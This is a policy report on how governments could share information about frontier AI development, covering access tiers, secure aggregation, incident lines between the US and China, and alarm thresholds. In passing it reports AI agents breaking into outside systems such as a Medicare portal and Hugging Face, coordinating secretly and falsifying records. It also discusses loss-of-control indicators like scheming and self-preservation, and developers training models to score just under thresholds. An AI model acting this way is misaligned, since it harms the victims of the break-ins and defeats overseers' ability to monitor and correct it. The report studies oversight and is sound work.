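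Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists the withheld records, which are the seven-page framework dated July 31, a draft executive order, and 28 messages telling AI laboratories which "trusted partners" could have early access to a model. Officials cited national security, the 2015 cyber-sharing law, commercial confidentiality and privileged discussions. No court had ruled on these justifications by early November.

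Officials have good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, because a developer that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it. They have much less reason to hide the framework's rules, since a start-up can't decide whether to volunteer its model without knowing who would see it and how officials would protect it. Officials say they derived the partner list from the laboratories' confidential customer lists, so national security and commercial secrecy both apply to it. CSET argues that the public needs to know who has access to abilities such as hacking, because those abilities could help individuals consolidate power. The government could publish the rules and the number of partners in each industry while withholding the partners' names and the test questions.

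### Sorting one training run into access tiers

An access tier is a group of readers entitled to the same level of detail. Belfield lists eight things a company could share before a training run and divides readers into the public and trusted actors, such as the company's home government. The table divides trusted actors into the regulator, which runs the shared picture; cleared readers, who hold security clearances; and allied readers, who are government testers abroad. Its example is an invented run of 8 × 10^26 FLOP from March 1 to June 30.

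| Item | Public | Regulator | Cleared | Allied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dates | Quarter in which training ends | Exact dates and any changes | Same as regulator | Month in which testing can start |
| Compute | Above 10^26 FLOP | Planned total and monthly progress | Same as regulator | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Training data | Whether it includes much biological sequence data | Types of data and protection against tampering | Any weapons-related material | Same as public |
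| Expected capability | Whether the company expects to cross a risk threshold | Forecast scores, with ranges | Forecasts for classified tests | Forecasts in areas they will test |
| Checks during training | Schedule | Result of each check | Results of classified tests | Results that show a shared danger |
| Computing cluster | Country | Site, owner, power source and capacity | Threats to the site | Country |
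| Security | Whether it meets the company's own standard | Measures taken and overall level | Known weaknesses and attempted break-ins | Overall level |
| Evaluators | Names and weeks allowed | Access and resources | Who is using weapons data | Names, to avoid duplicate tests |

The public column is vague because outsiders can combine facts that look harmless separately. At 30% utilisation, this run would need about 256,000 H100s. If the company published the exact dates and the site, an analyst could estimate the number of chips there from satellite images. Assuming utilisation of 15% to 35%, the analyst could estimate the run at between 4 × 10^26 and 9 × 10^26 FLOP, so keeping the total secret would protect little.

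Combining facts helps the regulator for the same reason. Belfield suggests comparing the dates, compute, dataset size and expected capability, which should roughly fit together. If a company forecast a weak model from a very large run, officials would have reason to ask why. One team needs to see all four figures to notice the mismatch, so an agency that split them between offices could not make this check.

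Some information doesn't fit neatly into one tier. Kolt and colleagues give the example of alignment techniques, methods for making a model follow its developers' intentions. Rivals would want them because they can make a model both safer and more useful. Tiers also slow down urgent warnings. If cleared analysts learned that a foreign service was targeting a computing cluster, they would need to tell its uncleared operator quickly. To reduce the delay, analysts could add a sentence to each secret entry, when they create it, that can be shared with uncleared people.

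### What an average hides

Industry-wide figures would reveal less about each company, but they could hide what officials need to see. If five developers each report how much AI has sped up their research, and officials plan to intervene when any company passes three times its earlier speed, a combined figure could hide the fact that one company has done so.

| Developer | Speed-up |
| --- | --- |
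| A | 1.4 |
| B | 1.5 |
| C | 1.5 |
| D | 1.6 |
| E | 4.0 |
| Average | 2.0 |

A reader who saw only the average would think the industry was comfortably below the limit, even though developer E was well past it. The median, 1.5, would hide E completely. The agency could instead publish that one of the five developers had passed the limit, but the other four would know it wasn't them and could probably guess which company it was from its hiring and products.

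With so few frontier developers, even an average reveals something to the companies included in it. In March, White House economic official Ryan Baasch counted "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If five companies reported, each could use the average and its own figure to work out the total for the other four. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies had a rule of thumb for health care surveys, which other industries also followed. It called for an outside party to run the survey, at least five companies to take part, no company to account for more than 25% of a figure, and the data to be more than three months old.

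A compute total for the five leading developers would fail that test. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had about 28% of their combined H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind about 26%. The age limit would also rule out near-real-time data. Aggregates can therefore inform the public about broad trends, but an agency deciding whether to pause work inside a company needs that company's own figures.

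### Trusted intermediaries

An intermediary collects sensitive information from several companies and passes on only what the others need. The Frontier Model Forum already does this for Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but SpaceXAI and smaller developers are not members. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security work, such as improving threat detection or testing models. These limits protect members' intellectual property and reduce antitrust risk. The Forum warns that companies will contribute less if sharing triggers a legal duty to report.

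A government intermediary could carry warnings in both directions. CSET suggests that if an evaluator reported that a model had become better at hacking, an agency such as CAISI could receive the report and send it to the Department of Homeland Security. Kolt and colleagues would let developers receive safety information from others only if they contributed their own, which discourages free riders. They also suggest that companies pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they report in good faith.

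Removing developers' names is less effective because, as Kolt and colleagues concede, readers may recognise a developer from the tests described in a report. They think trusted government readers should see the names anyway. An intermediary is most useful for passing on attack methods, which are useful whichever company found them. It can't hide a company's identity from officials who must decide whether to withdraw that company's model.

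### Answers without the raw data

Officials often need only the answer to a question, such as whether any internal model passed a certain score or whether more than half of a developer's compute went to capabilities research. They could get these answers without seeing the test transcripts or job log. CSET thinks privacy-enhancing technologies now make outside scrutiny possible without exposing intellectual property.

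One such technology, secure multiparty computation, can add up companies' figures without showing any of them to anyone else:

1. A developer that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research splits 64 into three random-looking numbers, such as 210, −95 and −51.
2. It sends each number to a different server. The other developers do the same with their figures.
3. Each server adds up the numbers it received and announces its total.
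4. The three totals together give the sum for all the developers.

The servers' operators can't work out any company's figure unless they pool what they received. Researchers in Boston used a similar method to measure pay gaps at more than 100 employers without seeing any employer's payroll. But if a developer lies by entering 40 instead of 64, the result won't reveal it, so auditors still have to check the inputs.

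Repeated questions can also reveal the secret. If officials could keep asking whether the share was above a given level, seven yes-or-no answers would narrow it to a single percentage point. A fixed list of questions would protect the company better but miss surprises. Before July 2026, for example, nobody would have thought to ask OpenAI whether its agents were coordinating an attack through a secret message board.

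The same approach can protect government secrets. In 2025 Anthropic and the Energy Department's nuclear security agency built a filter to detect dangerous nuclear questions. The agency supplied a list of warning signs without sharing its classified knowledge, and Anthropic tested the filter on invented conversations instead of real ones from its users. Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

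### If someone steals or misuses the picture

A central database would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people, including the files of security clearance applicants. In January 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' assessments of their own security weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that they had taken data, but warned the plants that the hackers might have seen it. A stolen database on AI development could show where a developer was training its next model, when it expected to finish and which security weaknesses it had not yet fixed.

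The agency could limit the damage by leaving raw logs with the companies and storing only answers and summaries. A company might then alter its logs before an inspection. To reveal any changes, the company could send the agency a digital fingerprint of each log when it is created, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Inspectors could later recalculate the code from the company's copy and compare the two. This would protect the logs better than one large archive would, but officials would have to wait for access in a crisis.

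Officials with legitimate access could misuse the picture too, by trading on it, helping a favoured company or punishing a critic. If US statistical agencies collect data under a promise of confidentiality, the law bars them from using it for enforcement, and an employee who wrongly discloses it can face up to five years in prison. But later governments may not keep such promises. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of census records for the war, and the next year the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

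A complete ban on using the data for enforcement would make the picture much less useful, since officials couldn't act on the most serious findings. A narrower rule could let them use the data to review models, warn defenders, pause dangerous work, set export controls and manage a crisis with another government, while barring its use in contract disputes or unrelated investigations. The agency would log every search by officials, and an inspector general outside its chain of command would review the logs and report abuses to Congress.

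## Could allied and rival governments share the same picture?

Allied governments could share much of the picture, because their testers already work together and their intelligence agencies exchange secrets. The United States and China could share far less, probably only definitions of incidents, urgent warnings and some safety lessons. Neither group has a continuous feed today. Allies occasionally test models together. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for AI incidents, but it still had no public rules in mid-November.

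### What governments share now

| Arrangement | What governments receive | Who takes part | How often |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint tests by AI safety institutes | Scores on common tests, lessons about method | Nine countries and the EU | Occasionally; the first three ran between November 2024 and July 2025 |
| International AI Safety Report | Summary of published research | Experts named by about 30 countries, including China | Yearly, with some shorter updates |
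| UN scientific panel on AI | Summary of published research | All UN members | Yearly |
| EU notifications | Notice of each model above the EU threshold | European Commission | Within two weeks of the threshold |
| OECD incident monitor | Press reports of AI incidents | Anyone | Daily |

The institutes' early joint tests used open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, so the testers didn't need the developers' permission. They learned how hard it is to get the same score from the same test in different countries, but little about unreleased models. In late 2024, the American and British institutes tested new versions of Claude and OpenAI's o1 together before release. They did this for particular models, not on a schedule.

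The two scientific reports bring together evidence that researchers have already published. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, a time horizon in a year-old report would be about ten times too short. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, updates its incident monitor every day, but it can't list an incident until the press has reported it. During the summer, when only OpenAI knew about the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, the monitor could not have shown it.

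The EU has the most regular flow of information. Developers report to the Commission, which must publish a list of the models concerned. The 27 member states sit on a board that advises the Commission. The AI Act also lets the Commission share confidential material with regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement. Britain could use such an agreement to read the safety reports that American developers file in Brussels.

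Allies could build on this fairly quickly. If British and American testers recorded the checkpoint, tools and token limit in the same way, each could use the other's results without repeating the work. The allies would have to agree on what the United States can do with shared results, since the June 2026 order on Fable 5 cut off British testers too. CAISI's safety reports are no longer public, so allies also depend on what it tells them privately.

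### The US–China incident line

The American and Chinese governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries' leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments during President Trump's visit to China two years later. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators now coordinate AI issues because they meet often and have a stable channel. The commentary predicted that the talks would lean towards trade and export controls.

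*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident line to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, and that the proposal did not include chip controls. The line would cover incidents that could affect national security, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026).

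The United States and China had both accepted the idea by September 26. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which match closely except that the White House refers to "SI incidents" and China to "AI incidents". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

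Bessent described the purpose more fully on November 10, saying he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that a week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the line, what would count as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. China's public summary also left out Bessent's items on testing and human control.

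The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips rented in other countries. The dialogue continued despite that dispute, which suggests that leaving chip controls out of the proposal was sensible. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December.

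TechSpot relays reports that in the spring of 2026 American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report, based on a chatbot's wrong answer, falsely linked its cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence report. If the boarding had gone ahead, Washington would have needed to explain the mistake quickly and in a way that Beijing had some reason to believe.

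OpenAI took about nine days to connect the July attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, and Beijing had called during that time, American officials could honestly have denied any knowledge and would then have had to correct themselves. The line therefore needs an agreed way to say "we are checking", with a deadline for the next message.

### Singapore's proposed pilot

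On October 28, at an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot for sharing AI incident reports across borders. Participating countries would first agree on categories of incident and what information to share, then test how to collect and exchange it securely before considering a wider framework, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). In September, Singapore, 21 other countries and the European Commission had signed a declaration on keeping frontier AI under human control.

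Wong wants the pilot to include near misses that existing rules don't cover. He argued that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments that use the models also see serious failures. Users' reports would give officials a source that developers can't edit, but they would miss attacks that the victim doesn't notice, such as the Medicare breach. The countries could build on the common format for incident reports that the OECD published in 2025.

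| Step | What governments have agreed | What is only proposed or expected | What has followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China incident line | To set it up | Prompt warnings of serious incidents | No public staffing, threshold or response rules by November 17 |
| US–China AI dialogue | To discuss risks and benefits, with a session in November | Exchange of testing practices | Leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen |
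| Military use of AI | Human involvement in major operations, by Bessent's account | Further safeguards | No published method of checking |
| Singapore pilot | Nothing yet | Common categories and secure exchange | Still a proposal |

### What could rivals tell each other?

| Item | What the sender gives up | Would rivals share it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions and severity scales | Almost nothing | Yes |
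| Warning that an agent is out of control | Some embarrassment | Probably, if foreign victims would notice anyway |
| Tests for loss of control | Little, if the scores stay private | Probably |
| Lessons from a failed safeguard | Some detail about weak points | In general terms |
| Software flaws that a model has found | The chance to fix or use them first | Rarely |
| Compute plans and training methods | A commercial and strategic advantage | No |
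| Model parameters | The model itself | No |

A warning can be useful without revealing how large a model is or how its developer trained it. If an American agent were attacking Chinese hospitals, Beijing would need to know when the attack started, how to recognise the agent's traffic, whether the developer could still stop the agent and whom to call. But Beijing would also learn that a particular company had lost control of an agent, so the company would probably resist sending the warning.

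Information about software flaws is harder to share. Since 2021, companies in China have had to report newly discovered flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours. American officials would worry that a flaw they disclosed might reach hackers working for the Chinese state, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about the National Security Agency. Each government could instead warn the company that makes the affected software and tell the other government only when a fix was ready.

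Sharing safety lessons, like sharing alignment techniques, can help a rival compete. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold back even these. Trump called existential fears about AI a conspiracy to help China, and Chinese state-backed media accused Anthropic's Dario Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States.

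The two sides would also raise different grievances on the line. Bessent has complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers use, and China could complain about American agents that escape from tests. An accusation about an attacker who downloaded a Chinese open-weight model might take weeks to settle, and handling it on the same channel could delay a warning about an agent that was still running.

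### China's own warning system

China's AI policy already resembles parts of the shared picture. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response to keep AI safe and controllable. The national emergency plan, revised that year, mentions AI security, and changes to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. In July 2025 China also published a plan for global AI governance that favours countries sharing information about AI safety threats.

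China already collects data under two sets of rules. Companies must test generative AI services for safety and register them with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. Since November 2025, network operators have also had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one to four hours, depending on the type of operator. New York and Illinois will give AI developers 72 hours. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese government portal, the agency running the portal would probably have to report it under the incident rules once it noticed the attack. The agent's developer would have no such duty.

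Chinese regulators also look for things that Western governments would not call incidents. Much of the testing before registration checks whether a chatbot produces content that the authorities ban, including political content. A joint definition of an incident would have to exclude banned content and cover only physical harm, damage to computer systems and agents that escape human control. China has not published a capability level at which a developer must alert the government, and outsiders can't tell how closely officials watch models that companies use only internally.

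### Lessons from the Chernobyl convention

On April 28, 1986, radiation alarms went off at Sweden's Forsmark power station, more than 1,000 km from Chernobyl, where a Soviet reactor had exploded two days earlier. Moscow did not announce the accident until that evening. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and it took effect a month after that.

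The convention covers a release of radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another country. The state where the release happens must immediately notify the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and follow up with details such as the weather, the likely course of events and the protective measures. Every member must also name a contact point that can be reached at all hours.

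Diplomats could copy most of this for AI. An AI convention could require a warning when an agent has entered, or is likely to enter, computer systems in another country without permission. The Medicare breach would have required a warning, but Anthropic's accidental visa applications would not have, because the company and the State Department are both American. Services Australia checked an email inbox daily, which would not have met the rule on contact points.

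The convention has no penalties, and it works best when neighbouring countries can measure the radiation themselves, which makes it pointless to stay silent about an accident. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that scientists later traced to the southern Urals, where Russia has a plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that an accident had happened there. Denying responsibility for an escaped AI agent is even easier, because the victim often can't tell whose it is.

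Governments also learn of nuclear accidents from operators they license and inspect. The US government does not license or inspect AI developers, so it could sign a notification convention and still have nothing to report until a company chose to inform it.

### Lessons from nuclear test monitoring

The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 has never come into force because nine countries whose ratification it needs, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Its monitoring network runs anyway, with about 300 stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive particles. They send the results to a data centre in Vienna, which gives every country that has signed the treaty the same raw data and analysis.

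When North Korea tested a bomb in February 2013, member states had a first estimate of the time, place and size in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. The data centre leaves governments to judge whether an explosion was nuclear, so countries can accept the measurements without first agreeing on what they mean politically. A similar centre for AI could publish what testers or satellites measured without declaring that a developer was dangerous.

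A government can also stop supplying data to the network. After a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian radiation stations stopped transmitting. Officials in Moscow argued that sending the data was voluntary. Other members noticed the gap within days because they knew which stations should have been reporting. A shared picture of AI would need a similar public list of expected reports, so that members could tell when one was missing.

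The comparison is weaker for the data themselves. Shock waves reveal that a bomb has exploded and roughly how large it was, but little about its design. Test results for an AI model can reveal its strengths, how testers got past its safeguards and what its developer is trying next. Those tests also require access to the model, so a distant station cannot run them. The nearest equivalent is satellite tracking of data centres, which covers China much less thoroughly than the United States.

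### Lessons from the missile-warning centre

In January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a research rocket rising off Norway and feared it might be an American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would sit side by side and share warning data on missile and space launches.

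The planned US-Russian missile-warning centre never opened. The governments spent years arguing over who would pay taxes on the American equipment and who would be liable for damage, and by then relations between them had worsened. In 2009 Presidents Obama and Medvedev promised to revive the centre, without success. Officers from the two countries had already shown that the idea could work by staffing a temporary centre together in Colorado around New Year 2000, when both governments feared that date errors in computers would cause false alarms.

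Simpler exchanges lasted longer. Since 1988, the United States and Russia have sent each other advance notices of long-range missile launches in a set format, and Russia said it would continue even after it suspended their last nuclear arms treaty in 2023. This is a good reason for the US–China line to begin with short standard messages instead of a shared control room.

Liability could delay the AI line too. If Washington told Beijing that an American company's agent had damaged a Chinese hospital, the hospital could use the message in a lawsuit. The two governments could agree in advance that an alert is not an admission of fault, and deal with compensation separately.

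In 2000, both governments ran the radars and satellites whose data they planned to share, but most of the data on AI belongs to companies, so a government could be willing to share data it doesn't have. A missile launch is also a clear event with a known time, while officials may disagree for weeks about whether an AI agent was out of control.

A line is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. Routine test messages would help build that habit and quickly show whether the person on duty could reach someone with the authority to act.

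### Would shared visibility calm a race or speed it up?

People who expect a shared picture to calm a race argue that governments overestimate what they can't see. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the American estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. Bessent made a similar case for the incident line when he said the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency". Any coordinated slowdown would also require visibility.

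But the United States kept building after learning that it was ahead, and it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. Seeing a rival do well can also create new pressure. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, cheap model in January 2025, Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, uses a mathematical model to explain how visibility could make a race more dangerous. Two teams each have an ability score and choose a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the higher value of ability minus care wins. The chance that the winner avoids a disaster equals its level of care. Enmity (e) measures how much a team minds losing to its rival. If e is 1, a team thinks a safe win by its rival is as bad as a disaster.

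1. Suppose the leader is ahead by L and chooses care s. The other team can overtake it by cutting its own care to just below s − L.
2. Overtaking gives that team a chance of about s − L of a safe win. Staying behind gives it a chance of s of a rival's safe win, which it values at 1 − e.
3. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if s − L > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > L ÷ e.
4. A leader that can see the gap will choose care of L ÷ e, just low enough to keep its place.

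If e is 1 and each team's ability falls at random between 0 and 0.9, the average lead is 0.3. The leader's level of care then also averages 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If neither team knows either ability, each chooses a level of care of 0.45, and the chance of disaster is 55%. Knowing both abilities makes the race more dangerous on average, because the leader cuts corners when its rival is close. It makes the race safer only when the lead is large.

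This model leaves out much that matters. It has one winner, a single round and no agreements, and neither team can see how careful the other is being. If teams could see each other's precautions, a leader could offer to be careful as long as its rival was too. A picture shared between rivals should therefore begin with incidents and safety practices. It should add capability scores or compute figures only as part of an agreement to limit capabilities or compute, because those measures most directly show how close the race is.

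Such an agreement looks unlikely soon. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that American laboratories must keep their lead, and Trump used the summit to argue against global rules, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi called for the technology to stay under human control, which is compatible with sharing warnings but does not commit China to disclosing anything in particular.

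### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier developer to question, but their citizens and agencies use frontier models. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from an American company, 83 days after it happened. Countries like Australia have a strong claim to incident warnings and to notice before they lose access to a model they depend on. The Chernobyl convention similarly gives states without reactors the same right to a warning as states with them.

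Governments of countries with frontier AI developers can object that sharing the picture with countries that have none makes leaks more likely and brings little in return. The objection is reasonable for unreleased models and the security of computing sites, and access tiers could keep such details from most readers. It is weaker for incidents, because countries without developers can report failures that developers never see. Some also host large data centres or make equipment that chip factories need, so they have data on compute that the United States and China lack.

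The test-ban network offers a model for including them. Many countries that have never had nuclear weapons host its stations, and in return they receive all the data, which some also use for tsunami warnings. A country that joined Singapore's pilot could contribute reports from its hospitals, banks and government agencies and receive other members' warnings in exchange. It could do this without asking companies for secrets or waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree.

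## How fresh must the data be, and when should it raise an alarm?

Old figures can mislead officials even if they were accurate when collected. Only incidents in progress need reporting within hours. Most other indicators are nearly as useful if they reach officials within about three weeks, and very frequent readings set off more false alarms. For each indicator, a government would have to decide how old the data can be and which value should prompt action.

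### How old figures mislead

Data age is the time between the date a figure describes and the moment someone reads it. If a measure doubles every d months, its current level is 2^(a/d) times a reported figure that is a months old. Rosen and Covino estimate that model performance doubles every four months. Suppose a developer reports its models' capabilities as of the last day of each quarter, and each report arrives 45 days later. The data would be about 1.5 months old on arrival and 4.5 months old when the next report arrives. At the estimated rate, current performance would be about 1.3 times the reported level at first and 2.2 times by the time the next report arrives.

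1. The report is 1.5 months old on arrival, and the true level is already 2^(1.5/4), or 1.3 times, the reported one.
2. Officials rely on it until the next report arrives three months later, when it is 4.5 months old.
3. By then the true level is 2^(4.5/4), or 2.2 times, the reported one.

Shorter reporting periods and shorter delays both help:

| Schedule | Data age when read | True level ÷ reported level |
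| --- | --- | --- |
| Quarterly, 45 days late | 1.5 to 4.5 months | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| Monthly, two weeks late | 2 to 6 weeks | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Every two weeks, one week late | 1 to 3 weeks | 1.04 to 1.13 |
| Daily, one day late | 1 to 2 days | About 1.01 |

Figures that cover a whole period, such as total agent-hours, include activity from well before the period ended. The activity in a quarterly total happened, on average, about a month and a half before the end of the quarter, which adds to any delay in reporting.

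Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and want indicators tracked in real time. The arithmetic supports updating more than once a year, but it doesn't justify a live feed of capability scores. Moving from a two-week schedule to a daily one would remove an error of at most 13%, while the choice of test tasks alone can change a time horizon by a factor of two.

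Old information also keeps some of its value. Australian officials heard of the Medicare breach 83 days late, but they still learned from the report how long OpenAI's monitoring had missed it. Intelligence analysts have found that an apparently minor item from months ago can make sense beside a new one, and that signs of an attack sometimes stop appearing in the final days before it. A display of only the latest entries could therefore show no sign of danger just before an attack. The picture should keep old entries and record both when each event happened and when the report of it arrived.

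### A pace for each kind of indicator

Incidents need to be reported within hours, while a response can still limit the damage. Hugging Face ended the July attack two days after detecting it, so a weekly feed could have arrived after the attack was over. Fast reporting helps only once someone has noticed the problem, which took OpenAI 54 days in the Medicare case.

Governments would need reports on compute use about every two weeks, because a developer can move chips between projects in days. If OpenAI had reversed its 59% August cut in Astra-class reinforcement-learning compute after a week, the quarterly average would have fallen by less than 5%.

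Evaluations should be run at each major checkpoint rather than on fixed dates. Results within two or three weeks are a realistic goal, since METR needs at least one to two weeks per model. The less often a model is tested, the lower the alarm must be set. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's plan for an "alert threshold", which flags that a model may reach a dangerous capability level before the next round of tests. If capability doubles every four months, a developer that tests every three months would have to set that threshold at 59% of the dangerous level, while one that tests every two weeks could set it at 92%. A margin for sudden jumps would lower both figures.

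Quarterly reports are frequent enough for tracking stocks of AI chips, because the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown by about 27% a quarter, which is within the margin of error of most sales estimates.

### From indicators to triggers

During the Cold War, American intelligence analysts feared another surprise attack like Pearl Harbor. They listed the steps an enemy would probably take before a war, such as calling up reservists, and watched for each one. They called an expected step an "indicator" and evidence that someone had taken it an "indication". Davis's *Strategic Warning* distinguishes tactical warning, which aims to stop a specific threat, from strategic warning, which describes broader dangers so that officials can prepare. In AI, tactical warning would suit an agent loose on another company's servers, and strategic warning a steady rise in models' biological skills.

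*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) applies this method to AI systems that escape human control. Its seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. It proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At Level 1, researchers see such behaviour only in laboratories and controlled tests. At Level 3, several incidents in live systems follow a consistent pattern. At Level 5, the controls have failed and corrections no longer work.

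The July attack on Hugging Face shows how hard the levels are to apply. One official could place it at Level 1 because it began in a test. Another could choose Level 4 because it did measurable harm and combined three indicators: the agents coordinated in secret, falsified records and took over an outside machine. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that at the highest levels AI systems may act too fast for people to contain them. Officials would need to agree on responses well before then, but the paper leaves the specifics to later work.

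Rosen and Covino propose that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence work with CAISI and the National Cyber Director to choose indicators that show when frontier models are approaching a level of national security concern. Each indicator would have a threshold that triggers a defined response, such as stronger export controls or more investment in automated cyber defence. Their memo does not set the thresholds.

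Sarma and colleagues advise against "trip wires" that start a strategic response automatically. AI models have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that researchers expected to remain difficult for years, and policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, experts dispute what crossing one means, and the right response depends on circumstances. Sarma and colleagues would instead use milestones to prompt a reassessment, for example if AI systems substantially automated more than half of AI research.

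If governments leave every response open, officials may argue while the event unfolds. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that disagreement over whether someone has crossed a threshold can block action, as it has in climate negotiations. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) borrows a compromise from banking. Regulators track how far lending, relative to the size of the economy, has risen above its usual level. When the gap widens, they must decide publicly whether banks should hold more capital, but they may decide against it. Mehta proposes a similar index for surges in AI capability, but controls would tighten immediately if a model crossed a danger threshold set in advance.

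This suggests dividing responses by how easily officials can reverse them. An alarm could automatically trigger the preservation of logs, a second test and a call to a named official. A person would have to decide whether to withdraw a model or pause research, and give reasons by a deadline.

The reporting triggers in the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require confirmed harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compared these laws with an escalation framework that it tested on ten incidents. Just as World Health Organization rules require countries to report any case of smallpox, Gomez and colleagues would require a report of any case of three kinds of event: help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's parameters, and a developer's loss of control.

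Some harms have no single starting event. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then about 500,000 people, showed signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger based on whether such harm exists would never switch off. With 1.2 billion users, the same rate would mean 840,000 people, so a trigger based on the number of people affected would go off just because ChatGPT had grown. Gomez and colleagues therefore recommend acting on an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. They add that a trigger fails if it needs data nobody holds.

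### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose officials check 30 indicators every week, perhaps six for each of five developers. Each reading has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. Two real events happen in a year, and the system has an 80% chance of detecting each.

1. Thirty indicators read 52 times give 1,560 readings, and 1% of them is about 16 false alarms a year.
2. The system detects 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 real events.
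3. Of about 17 alarms, 1.6 are real, or 9%.

Daily readings with the same error rate would produce about 110 false alarms a year, and only 1.4% of all alarms would be real. Officials could reduce the false alarms with a stricter threshold, but they would then miss more real events. Frequent readings are therefore worth having only where an early response matters.

A second, independent check makes alarms much more reliable. If it confirms 5% of false alarms and 80% of real ones, about 0.8 false alarms and 1.3 real ones remain each year, so 62% of confirmed alarms are real. But the two steps together catch only 64% of real events, so officials would miss one about every 17 months, compared with one every 30 months without the second check. An unconfirmed alarm should therefore stay open for a while.

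The independence of the two checks matters as much as their accuracy. If both relied on the same faulty developer log, the second might confirm half of the false alarms, and only 14% of confirmed alarms would be real.

How officials should respond to an alarm also depends on how likely it is to be real. If the probability is 9%, a response is worthwhile on average only if it would prevent harm worth more than about 11 times its cost. That easily justifies a phone call to the developer but may not justify switching off a model used by millions of people. At 62%, the harm prevented needs to be worth only about 1.6 times the cost.

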